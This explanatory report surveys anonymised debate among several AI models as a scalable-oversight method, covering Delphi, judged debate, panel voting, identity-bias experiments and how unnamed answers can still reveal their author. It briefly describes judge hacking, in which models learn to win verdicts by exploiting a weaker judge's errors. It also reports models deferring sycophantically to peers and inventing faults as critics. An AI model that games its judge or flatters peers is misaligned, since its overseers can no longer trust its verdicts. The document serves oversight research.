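# Anonymised debate between several AI models as a way to oversee them: rounds, votes and judges

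## The oversight problem and the method in outline

In anonymised debate, several AI models check one another's work. The models first answer the same question separately. A program removes the names from their answers, and the models then read and criticise the unnamed texts over a fixed number of rounds. At the end, either the models vote or a judge who took no part in the discussion picks an answer. The judge may be a person, or an AI model weaker than the ones that wrote the answers. The method draws on research on debate between AI systems, which began in 2018 as a proposal for supervising machines more capable than their supervisors. It also draws on the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s to pool expert opinion.

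### Why a supervisor needs help

Developers train AI models partly on ratings. A person or another model marks an answer as good or bad, and training makes answers like those marked good more likely. This works only if the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable and the second only withholds a reward. Human ratings are also expensive, and ratings by models are brittle and open to exploitation.

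The difficulty continues after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes how someone using a finished model usually has one answer and must decide whether to accept it. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judge the work of a more capable AI system, during or after training. Many of these methods use other models as helpers. There is some reason to expect this to work, because earlier research cited by Elasky and colleagues found that larger models are better critics, although their answers are also harder to criticise. The same literature found that model critics sometimes invent faults, so a supervisor cannot simply believe them.

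Suppose a hospital manager has to decide whether a change to the program that calculates drug doses is safe to install, but cannot read the code well enough to tell. Five AI models examine the change. Models A, B and C answer that it is safe. D and E answer that it is unsafe, because the changed program doubles the dose whenever a nurse enters a patient's age as zero. D and E are right, but the manager knows only that three models answered "safe" and two answered "unsafe".

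In this case the manager could find the right answer by running the program with an age of zero. Many questions have no such test, or have one that only a specialist would know how to run. If the models split three to two on one of these questions, the manager has to work out the right answer from what they write.

### Two practices called debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a tool of oversight in 2018. In their scheme, which this report calls judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The method rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In an early experiment, debaters revealed pieces of information about an image to a judge who had a limited view of it, and this helped the judge classify images more accurately. Researchers usually compare judged debate with consultancy, in which a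 single model argues for one answer to the same judge.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate, but the consultant in those experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues argue that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look weaker than it is. In their version, a proposer argues for the answer it produced, and a critic can agree or disagree.

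In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues used the word "debate" for a different method, in which a panel of models exchange answers, revise them after reading what the others wrote, and settle the matter by majority vote. The literature calls this multi-agent debate, but "panel discussion" is a less confusing name, because no model has to take an opposing side and no outsider decides. Panel discussion is meant to make the models' own answer more accurate, whereas judged debate is meant to enable a weaker supervisor to choose.

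The dose program shows how different the two practices are. In a panel discussion, the number of models on each side influences everyone from the start, since D and E each read three answers that contradict theirs and one that agrees. In a judged debate, one model argues that the change is safe and another argues that it is not, so the judge may never learn that the panel split three to two. A result about one practice is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when both papers have "debate" in the title.

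### The Delphi method

Panel discussion resembles a much older technique for human experts. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, four of the seven were economists, and their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. RAND kept the study secret for about ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then publicly described the technique as a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback of opinion in between, meant to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Nobody could check the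 bomb estimate, and narrowing the range does not help if the resulting estimate is wrong.

Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) lists three features of the method. Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) counts the repeated rounds as a separate feature, giving the four that most later writers list.

The first feature is anonymity. Members answer by private questionnaire, which reduces the influence of a dominant individual. Psychologists had found that a committee's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and that people's success in swaying the group does not correlate significantly with their competence in the problem. Anonymity also supports the second feature, repeated rounds, because people can change their minds from one questionnaire to the next without losing face.

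Between rounds, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, typically the median and the range that covers the middle half. Dalkey meant this controlled feedback to reduce what he called noise, the large share of committee talk that serves the members' interests and doesn't help solve the problem. In fuller versions of the method, members whose estimates are far from the median have to give their reasons, which the organiser shares with the group anonymously.

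The last feature is statistical pooling, in which the group's answer is the median, or sometimes the mean, of the final estimates. Members do not have to agree, so there is less pressure to conform, and every member's estimate counts towards the result. Dalkey regarded a spread of opinion at the end as normal.

Some of these human faults, such as the wish to save face, have no obvious counterpart in a language model, but others may well have one. A model that sees a well-known model's name above an answer may give the answer more weight than its content deserves. This is a case of identity bias, which means weighing an answer by who wrote it. A model may also give in to the majority when it is outnumbered.

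*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports an experiment in which ten graduate students answered twenty almanac questions, such as "How many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965?" For each question, one group of five answered by questionnaire and the other discussed it face to face. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the consensus from discussion on 7. This difference was too small to be significant by itself, but questionnaires also tended to do better in other experiments. Overall, Dalkey found that group estimates more often than not got worse after discussion and improved after anonymous feedback.

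It is harder to say which feature produced the benefit. Dalkey's 1967 paper describes an experiment in which 23 people received feedback after the first round, while a control group of 11 answered the same questions again without it. The control group ended up about as accurate. In that experiment at least, a good part of the benefit came from considering the questions a second time.

Later assessments of Delphi disagree. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique published by RAND itself, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Rowe and Wright, with 27 more years of studies, counted five in which Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings, one in which they lost and one tie. Compared with the average of estimates from people who never interacted, Delphi groups did better in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright also criticise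 laboratory studies for often testing simplified versions of Delphi with students instead of experts, so it is uncertain how far any of the results generalise.

Delphi's statistical argument is less useful for a question with two answers. For numerical estimates, Dalkey noted that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group, which is nearly a tautology. If "safe" is 0 and "unsafe" is 1, the five models in the dose example answer 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The median is 0, which is the majority's answer and is wrong. The guarantee still holds, because 0 is exactly as close to the truth as the answers from A, B and C, but it doesn't help. Numerical estimates can err on opposite sides of the truth and offset one another. With only two answers, this can't happen, and pooling can only return what most members already believe. Dalkey also noted that a group has at least as much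 information as any of its members, and at least as much misinformation.

Several research teams have rebuilt Delphi with AI models as the experts. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a method for estimating quantities in risk models, each simulated expert gives an estimate. Another model, the mediator, then writes up summary statistics, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement, without attributing any view to a particular expert. Each expert uses this summary to revise its estimate. A round, in this sense, is one step in which every participant writes once, having seen a fixed set of earlier texts but nothing that the others are writing at the same time.

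Aiming for consensus can itself do harm here. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) warn that Delphi panels seeking agreement can drift toward the lowest common denominator and sideline minority insights. D and E's objection about patients aged zero is one such insight.

### The combined procedure

Put together, the parts from Delphi, panel discussion and judged debate give the following procedure.

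1. Each model on the panel answers the question alone and gives its reasons. The organiser keeps a copy of these first answers.
2. A program removes every label that shows which model wrote an answer, including any sign that an answer is the reader's own. This is anonymisation.
3. Each model reads the unnamed answers and criticises them.
4. Each model reads the criticisms and either keeps its answer or revises it. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a number of rounds that the organiser fixed in advance.
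5. A program counts the final answers. If the rule is a vote, the majority's answer stands and the procedure ends.
6. If the rule is a judgment, someone outside the panel reads the exchange, still without names, and decides. A jury of several judges, whose verdicts the organiser combines, can take the place of the single judge.
7. Before anyone relies on the outcome, the organiser runs the whole procedure on questions with known answers and counts how often it gets them right.

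LLM Council, a small program that Andrej Karpathy released in November 2025, illustrates the early steps. According to the description by Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), the program sends a question to several models, asks them to review and rank each other's work, and has a "Chairman LLM" produce the final response. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy* reports that the default panel was GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini as chairman. The models ranked anonymised answers. Karpathy wrote the program in a weekend, for fun, and said he would not maintain it.

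LLM Council follows steps 1 to 3 and then departs from the list. The models rank the answers but never revise their own. The chair then reads the question, the answers and the rankings and writes a new text, without being bound by the rankings. The chair is not a judge in the sense of step 6, because it belongs to the panel, is as capable as the other members, and has already answered the question. If model A were the chair in the dose example, a model that had just called the change safe would write the final answer on whether it was safe.

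When Karpathy used the program to read book chapters, the models regularly ranked GPT-5.1's commentary first and Claude's last. Karpathy himself found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini's commentary. This is only an anecdote, and the disagreement was about taste, so there is no right answer to check the rankings against. But the models agreed with one another and disagreed with their user, and hiding the names did not prevent this.

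### Where a vote decides and where a judge decides

Steps 5 and 6 fail for different reasons, so they need different protection.

A majority vote is right only if most of the voters end up right. For the dose program, at least one of A, B and C has to change sides while D and E both hold firm. If D gives way to the majority instead, the count becomes four to one and the wrong answer looks stronger than before. To guard against this, the organiser wants panel members that do not tend to be wrong on the same questions and that change their answers because of the arguments rather than the count.

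The size of a panel is a poor guide to the first of these. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi panel of 50 virtual experts in 40 different roles, from technology futurist to regulatory policy analyst, all played by one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. The paper credits the variety of roles with more accurate and robust forecasts. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be.

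A judge, by contrast, can be right when most of the panel is wrong. One correct member is enough, provided that its argument reaches the judge and the judge can follow it. But a fluent wrong argument may also convince the judge. Judge hacking occurs when models learn to win verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors. Safeguards therefore have to address both the judge and what the judge reads, for instance by asking for evidence that the judge can test. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only where the judge treated the critic's words as a claim to verify instead of merely summarising them as testimony. In the manager's case, this means running the program with an age of zero, not just noting that D has raised a concern about patients aged zero.

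Some designs use both. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) is about when to overturn a majority vote, which is the situation in the dose program. The models answer independently and then discuss for two rounds, under instructions to change their answers only for a concrete logical reason and never just because others disagree. GPT-4o, which takes no part in the discussion, then reads the majority's and the minority's reasoning and judges the quality of each without knowing the correct answer. This kind of design can overturn the vote in favour of D and E. Unlike a plain vote, it can also overturn a majority that was right, so its value depends on how often it does each. Each model can also see from its prompt which of the answers was its own, so the discussion is not fully anonymous in the sense of step 2.

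### Which parts researchers have tested together

Most experiments use only a few of the steps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) combines judged debate with verdicts from several judges. It reports that debate significantly improved the accuracy of human judges, while the results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant gains to declines. The table compares this combination with the others.

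| Study | Parts combined | What settled the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dalkey, with human groups | Anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback | The median of the final estimates |
| *Scalable Delphi* | The same parts, with AI models as experts and mediator | A summary statistic of the final estimates |
| Misaghi and colleagues | Independent answers, one anonymous exchange of reviews and rankings | A chair drawn from the panel |
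| *Minority Sentinel* | Independent answers, two rounds of discussion, a majority count | The vote, which an outside model's assessment can help overturn |
| Elasky and colleagues | A proposer, a critic and two rounds of speeches | A weaker AI judge |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Judged debate and several judges | Individual verdicts or the judges' combined votes |

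Of these, *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to the whole procedure. The researchers adapted Karpathy's code and gave it 100 written cases of eye disease. They set up three councils of four models each: one of leading commercial models, one of faster commercial models and one of open-source models. Each member answered alone, then reviewed and ranked all four unnamed answers, including its own. A chair then combined everything into one diagnosis and treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not on any of the councils, graded the results.

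Every council did better than the average of its members. The leading commercial models reached the correct diagnosis in 90.8% of cases on average and their council in 95.0%. For the faster models the figures were 86.5% and 96.0%, and for the open-source models 83.2% and 91.0%. The share of answers that could have harmed a patient fell by more, from 22.5% to 10.0%, from 31.8% to 16.0% and from 38.5% to 22.0% respectively.

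These results support using a council to get better answers, but they bear only indirectly on oversight. A supervisor who could identify the best member in advance might do as well by asking that model alone, and the average does not rule this out. The comparison also tests the hidden names, the reviews and the chair's access to four answers together, so it cannot show what any one of them contributed. No member revised its answer after reading the reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers using the experts' solutions, which a supervisor who needs help would not have. The chair, the highest-ranked model in its group, wrote up the council's answer in the same format as any single model's, so a hospital manager who received such an answer about the dose program would not see the three-to-two split that might have prompted a second look.

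## Removing names from the answers

An answer can carry two kinds of label. One names the model that wrote it, such as GPT-5.1, and the other tells each panel member whether the answer is its own or from another member (a peer). Step 2 of the procedure removes both, but most experiments have removed only one. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested the own-or-peer label. It used panel discussions, so its results concern how panel members influence one another and don't show whether a supervisor can find the right answer afterwards.

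### What changes in the prompt

In the labelled version of the discussion, each model receives the question again, followed by its own previous answer and a peer's answer. In the unlabelled version, it receives the same two answers, including their reasoning, as two numbered opinions. If D reads A's answer about the dose program, the two prompts compare as follows.

| | With labels | Without labels |
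|---|---|---|
| D's answer ("unsafe") | Under the heading "This was your most recent opinion" | "Agent Opinion 1" or "Agent Opinion 2" |
| A's answer ("safe") | Under the heading "Based on the following other agents' opinions" | "Agent Opinion 1" or "Agent Opinion 2" |
| Order | D's own answer always comes first | Random |
| Final instruction | Consider "these agents' opinions" and give an updated response | The same |

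Neither prompt names a model. In the main experiments every panel consisted of copies of one model, so there were no different names to hide.

The prompts also differ in answer order and wording. The labelled prompt always puts the model's own answer first, while the anonymised prompt orders the answers randomly, so a tendency to favour the last answer would look like deference to peers. In the labelled prompt's final instruction, "these agents" most naturally means the other agents, so a model that sides with its peer may partly be doing what the prompt asks. A labelled prompt with random order and neutral wording would have separated these effects.

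### Conformity and obstinacy

Choi and colleagues count only the cases in which a model and its peer gave different answers in the previous round. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the model switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because a model can also move to a third answer. Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, had a conformity of 0.437 and an obstinacy of 0.313 on hard science questions, so it gave a third answer in a quarter of the cases.

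The gap between the measures, conformity minus obstinacy, is positive if a model sides with its peer more often than with itself. For a panel of identical models that cannot tell their own answers from others', the gap should average zero. Suppose two copies split between answers X and Y. Each copy is as likely to have written X as Y, and if it picks X at the same rate whichever it wrote, it will side with its peer as often as with itself. A model that chose at random or always picked the longer answer would also average zero, so a gap of zero is evidence of impartiality about authorship but not of good judgement. In a panel of stronger and weaker models, zero would be the wrong target, since the weaker ones should change their answers more often.

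Conformity also overstates how much peers influence one another, because models sometimes change their answers on their own. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions. When the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each one to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. Only 3,277 of 5,200 answers (63%) stayed the same, so some switches to a peer's answer would have happened anyway. Comparing labelled and unlabelled discussions, as Choi and colleagues do, removes much of this problem, because models reconsider their answers in both.

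### How labels can shift a belief

To separate the effect of labels from that of prior belief, Choi and colleagues treat a model's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. (The technical name is a Dirichlet-compound-multinomial model.) The chance that the model gives a particular answer is that answer's count divided by the total. Reading an answer adds to its count, and the amount added can depend on whose answer it is. With a self weight for the model's own answer and a peer weight for the other, the formulas after one round are:

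- conformity = (count for the peer's answer + peer weight) / new total
- obstinacy = (count for own answer + self weight) / new total

Suppose D has a count of 3 for its own answer, "unsafe", and 2 for A's answer, "safe", so it answers "unsafe" 60% of the time before reading anything. Suppose also that D gives its peer's answer a weight of 2 and its own a weight of 1 when the answers are labelled. Without labels, D cannot tell which answer is its own, so it gives each a weight of 1.

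| | Count for "unsafe" (own) | Count for "safe" (peer's) | Obstinacy | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Without labels | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |

With labels, D becomes as likely to say "safe" as "unsafe", although it was initially more likely to say "unsafe" and A's answer deserved no extra weight. D remains more likely to say "unsafe" when the labels are removed.

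Subtracting obstinacy from conformity splits the gap into two terms:

gap = [(count for peer's answer − count for own answer) + (peer weight − self weight)] / new total

The first bracket is the belief term and the second is the identity term. In the labelled case they are (2 − 3)/8 and (2 − 1)/8, or −1/8 and +1/8. They cancel, so the raw gap is zero even though D is biased. A raw gap of zero therefore does not rule out bias.

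The identity bias coefficient is meant to solve this by subtracting the gap without labels from the gap with them. It is positive if labels moved the model towards its peer, which the literature calls sycophancy, and negative if they moved it towards itself, which is called self-bias. In the example it is 0 − (−1/7), or 1/7. Choi and colleagues also equate the coefficient with the identity term, which here is 1/8. The two are exactly equal only if removing the labels leaves the total weight unchanged, for example if both answers then get a weight of 1.5. The difference is small here, but the measured coefficient only approximates the quantity in the theory.

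Choi and colleagues fitted the model to three combinations of AI model and question set. For Qwen-7B on medical questions, the fitted conformity with labels was 0.707 and the observed figure was 0.709. The fit was looser on hard science questions, with a fitted figure of 0.719 and an observed one of 0.647. The model describes the behaviour reasonably well, but it leaves out the quality of answers, an important factor that the researchers list for future versions. An answer currently adds the same weight whether its argument is excellent or absurd.

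### What Choi, Zhu and Li measured

The experiment used five models: Llama-8B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In these names, "8B" means about 8 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each panel had five copies of one model, and each copy read one peer's answer. The questions came from four benchmarks: 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 272 professional medicine questions from the exam collection MMLU, 300 passages to complete with common sense (HellaSwag) and 300 school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

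The table gives the gap between conformity and obstinacy after the first round of discussion, first with labels and then without.

| Model | Science | Medicine | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
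| Qwen-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

In 18 of the 20 combinations, labels moved the models towards their peers' answers. The two exceptions were Mistral-7B on mathematics and Mistral-7B on medicine, where the effect was tiny. The effect was largest for Qwen-32B on medicine. With labels, it took its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without them, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Both answers came from copies of the same model, so the peer's was no more likely to be right and there was no justification for deferring to it four times out of five.

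One published transcript concerns a seven-month-old baby with persistent diarrhoea after a gut infection. A copy of Llama-8B had correctly chosen temporary lactase deficiency, a shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer had argued that lactose in the baby's formula was the likely cause, which supports the same diagnosis, but had picked fructose intolerance. When the answers were labelled, the first copy worked through the case again and reached the right diagnosis, but switched to the peer's option "considering the agents' opinions". Without labels, it compared the two explanations and kept the right answer. This is a selected example of the behaviour the statistics count, in which a model changes its answer without finding a fault in its reasoning.

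### Whether accuracy improves

Less deference can help models keep right answers, but it can also stop them from correcting wrong ones, so Choi and colleagues measured two further rates. The subversion rate is how often a model with the right answer ends up wrong after reading a peer's wrong answer. The correction rate is how often a model with a wrong answer ends up right after reading a peer's right one. For Qwen-32B on medicine, removing labels cut subversion by 64.3% and correction by 14.9%. Subversion also fell by a larger percentage than correction in most other combinations of model and subject.

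These percentages do not show whether accuracy rises, because each is relative to a different starting rate. Accuracy rises only if the number of right answers saved exceeds the number of corrections lost. Suppose that with labels the subversion rate is 70% and the correction rate is 90%. These rates are illustrative, but they fit the published results. If one answer in each disagreement is right, they give an average conformity of 80% with labels and about 51% without. Suppose also that for 200 out of 1,000 answers, either the model or its peer is right, but not both.

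| Who is right at the start | Labels | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader in 100 cases, the peer in 100 | Yes | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| | No | 25 | 77 | 52 |
| The reader in 40 cases, the peer in 160 | Yes | 28 | 144 | 116 |
| | No | 10 | 123 | 113 |

In a panel of equals, removing labels raises accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. When a weak model reads a stronger peer's answer, removing labels slightly lowers accuracy, because the weak model was usually right to defer. At these rates, removing labels starts to lower accuracy once the peer is the correct one about 3.4 times as often as the reader. The experiment used copies of one model, so it tested only the case where removing labels helps.

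Even there, accuracy hardly changed when labels were removed. An appendix describes it as "largely unchanged" on all four benchmarks for both Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B. Choi and colleagues had expected this, since removing labels gives the panel no new evidence and, in their theory, discussion alone does not raise expected accuracy. There are also more ordinary reasons, which are that the medical result for Qwen-32B is a striking case, disagreements may be rare, and a majority vote does not improve when a fifth model joins four that were already right.

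Labels can also help, because a model that can tell which answer is its own has a reason to keep it, and sometimes that answer is right. The researchers looked at five cases in which Llama-8B kept a right answer with labels but lost it without them. In four, without labels, it gave the answers equal weight and switched to the wrong one. In the fifth, it wrote at length and never gave a final answer.

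### Whether anonymisation eliminates the bias

Choi and colleagues write that anonymisation "eliminates" identity bias. This is true by definition under their measure, the identity bias coefficient, which is the change that anonymisation causes. A large coefficient shows that removing the labels made a large difference, but it cannot show whether any bias remains.

The gap that remains without labels is a better test, because it should be near zero for identical models. Its average size across the 20 combinations, ignoring signs, fell from 0.23 to 0.07 when the labels were removed. Ten of the remaining gaps were positive and ten negative, as one would expect if the labels had been the main cause. But the gap grew in size in four combinations. Llama-8B on medicine went from favouring its peer by 0.151 to favouring itself by 0.157. Its coefficient of 0.307 is one of the larger reductions reported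 in the study, even though the gap did not shrink. Mistral-7B favoured itself on all four benchmarks without labels.

Chance may explain some of this, since the published results have no margins of error. A model may also recognise its own writing style without a label. "Greatly reduced in most cases" would be a fairer description than "eliminated".

### Personas, more peers and more rounds

The main experiment used more uniform panels than a supervisor would want. An appendix describes "heterogeneous" panels, but these were still copies of one model, each instructed to take a different persona (assistant, doctor, psychologist, mathematician or programmer). On the medical questions, labels had less effect in these panels than in the uniform ones. The coefficient was 0.374 instead of 0.408 for Qwen-7B, 0.390 instead of 0.584 for Qwen-32B, and 0.122 instead of 0.200 for GPT-OSS-20B. The gaps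 left after anonymisation were about twice as large as in the uniform panels or somewhat more, though all stayed below 0.09. These results don't show what happens when Claude, Gemini and GPT, which differ in knowledge and style, discuss a question together.

The coefficient for the effect of labels was higher in the second round than in the first, presumably because the models were then reacting to answers that deference had already shaped. An organiser who removes labels should therefore do so in every round.

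The paper is inconsistent about the number of peers. Its main text warns that identity bias can compound as peers are added, but its appendix reports that for Qwen-7B the coefficient fell on every benchmark when the model faced four dissenting peers instead of one. The coefficient measures only the effect of labels, and a majority exerts pressure with or without them, so the fall does not mean that a majority exerts less pressure than a single peer.

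The dose program shows how strong that pressure can be. D starts with the same counts as before, 3 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", and reads all five answers without labels, each with a weight of 1. D and E add 2 to "unsafe", and A, B and C add 3 to "safe". Both counts are then 5, so D is as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one. With labels and a peer weight of 2, D would say "safe" 57% of the time. Removing the labels helps, but counting the answers still erases D's initial lead for "unsafe".

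### Evidence from newer models

All five models in the experiment are small by 2026 standards, so the leading models may behave differently. The closest replication is *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026), which adapts the identity bias coefficient to a system that scores political statements. A panel of three models scored each of 30 statements for argument, respect and emotional appeal. When the scores differed enough, each model received the others' scores and reasons and could revise its own. Dietrich tested single-model panels of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one panel that mixed all three.

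Hiding model names in the exchange between panel members had almost no effect (−0.018 to +0.003). When Dietrich also hid the name of the model that supplied background facts, the coefficients were +0.030 for Claude, +0.037 for Gemini and +0.087 for GPT, but −0.031 for the mixed panel. Dietrich concludes that mixed panels are more robust to identity bias and that hiding only some names can conceal that bias.

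The data are too noisy to support either conclusion. None of the effects was statistically significant, and when Dietrich ran the fully labelled condition twice, the two results for Gemini differed by 0.062, a larger difference than three of the four effects just listed. Dietrich hid model names but, unlike Choi and colleagues, did not mix a model's own scores with those of its peers, so the two experiments tested different labels. Because political statements have no agreed correct score, the study also could not measure accuracy.

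Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, varied the label on a single message from one model to another. The receiving model had its own evidence, such as passages of text, and the message sometimes contained a wrong answer. They found no detectable difference in how often the receiver abandoned a right answer, whether the message was labelled as a teammate's output, labelled as an unverified tool's output, or given no source. For two of the receivers, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, they could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points on one set of questions.

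The content of the messages did the damage. Across the main experiments, receivers abandoned 297 (11%) of the 2,667 answers they could get right alone. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers examined closely, the receiver adopted the exact wrong answer in the message. This was a handover between two models, not a panel discussion, but it suggests that a wrong answer can still mislead other models after anonymisation.

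Labels may matter more when they imply authority. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) attributed the same yes-or-no answers to experts, friends or other language models. The answers were right only half the time, so no group deserved more trust than another. Even so, answers attributed to human experts swayed the models more than answers attributed to other language models.

Current models rate work differently depending on whether it is labelled as their own or another model's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it called it the work of "another language model", regardless of who had chosen it. Six models both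 raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

This is the opposite of the deference that Choi and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference. Chae and colleagues' models scored one item at a time, with no right answer. Choi and colleagues' models answered a question again after reading a response that disagreed with theirs. In the combined procedure, models do both, first criticising answers and then revising their own. Labels could therefore make a model too harsh on its peers at step 3 and too ready to follow them at step 4, which is a reason to remove the labels from both steps.

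### Removing the label without removing the answer

Two experiments suggest that leaving a model's own answer out of the prompt is a mistake, even though it would be a simpler way to stop the model favouring that answer.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model. When the advice contradicted its first choice, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 39% of the time if that choice was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden. The model held firm because it treated the visible answer as its own. When the researchers told it that the answer had come from a different model, it changed from that answer about as often when it was visible as when it was hidden (33% against 31%,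 averaged over all kinds of advice).

The own-answer label strengthened resistance in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, whereas labels mostly weakened it in Choi and colleagues' experiment. The difference may be due to the format. Kumaran and colleagues presented the first answer as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation and gave the advice without an argument. Choi and colleagues quoted both answers in a fresh prompt, with a full argument for each. Gemma was also oversensitive to contradiction. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the advice's stated reliability justified.

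Newer models can depend even more on seeing their earlier answers. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had a model complete a factual statement and then read the same wrong completion from three scripted peers. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89% when the researchers replaced that answer with a note that it had been submitted.

An organiser should therefore keep every reader's own answer in the set and remove only the marks that identify it. D should see all five assessments of the dose program in random order, including its own. If the software left out D's answer, D would read three assessments that call the program safe and one that calls it unsafe, and would see its own argument about patients aged zero only if E had also made it.

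## What unnamed answers still reveal, and what anonymity costs

An answer with the model's name removed still has that model's vocabulary, formatting and opinions, which often identify it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) trained a program to guess which of five models had written a text: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. After training on 10,000 labelled answers per model, the program picked the right model for 97.1% of new answers.

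To find out where the clues were, the researchers altered the texts and retrained the program on the altered versions. They did the same for four small open models. GPT-4o mini paraphrased, translated and summarised the texts.

| What the program saw | Five chatbots | Four small models |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting (headings, bold text, lists) | 73.1% | 77.7% |
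| A paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 25% |

The program can identify most authors from word choice alone, since shuffling the words removes every other clue and lowers accuracy by only eight points. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Accuracy stays above 90% even after paraphrasing replaces many of these words, so the models must also differ in what they say. Models from one family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the program was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

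These were answers to open-ended prompts, which leave an author a lot of freedom. *Beyond Via* (2026) describes a harder case, in which different models had only polished the abstracts of academic papers. It reports accuracy of around 80–90% for telling two models apart and about 60% for four. Panel answers probably lie between these cases, because the question fixes the subject but not the argument.

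### Linking a criticism to its author

In the combined procedure, each model writes an answer and then criticises the others, so readers see several texts by the same author. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) studied the equivalent problem among human scientists, who often review papers for a venue where they have also submitted one. They took 298 signed reviews from the publishing platform F1000, removed the names, and tried to match each review to the reviewer's own paper among a median of 414 candidates. Their program compared the review's subject matter and style with each paper's abstract and its authors' replies to their own reviewers. A language model then rescored the 20 most likely papers.

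With GPT-6 Luna as the language model, the right paper ranked first for 34.6% of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4%. Random ranking would give 0.5% and 5.3%. With the stronger GPT-6 Astra, the right paper ranked first for 56.4% of reviews.

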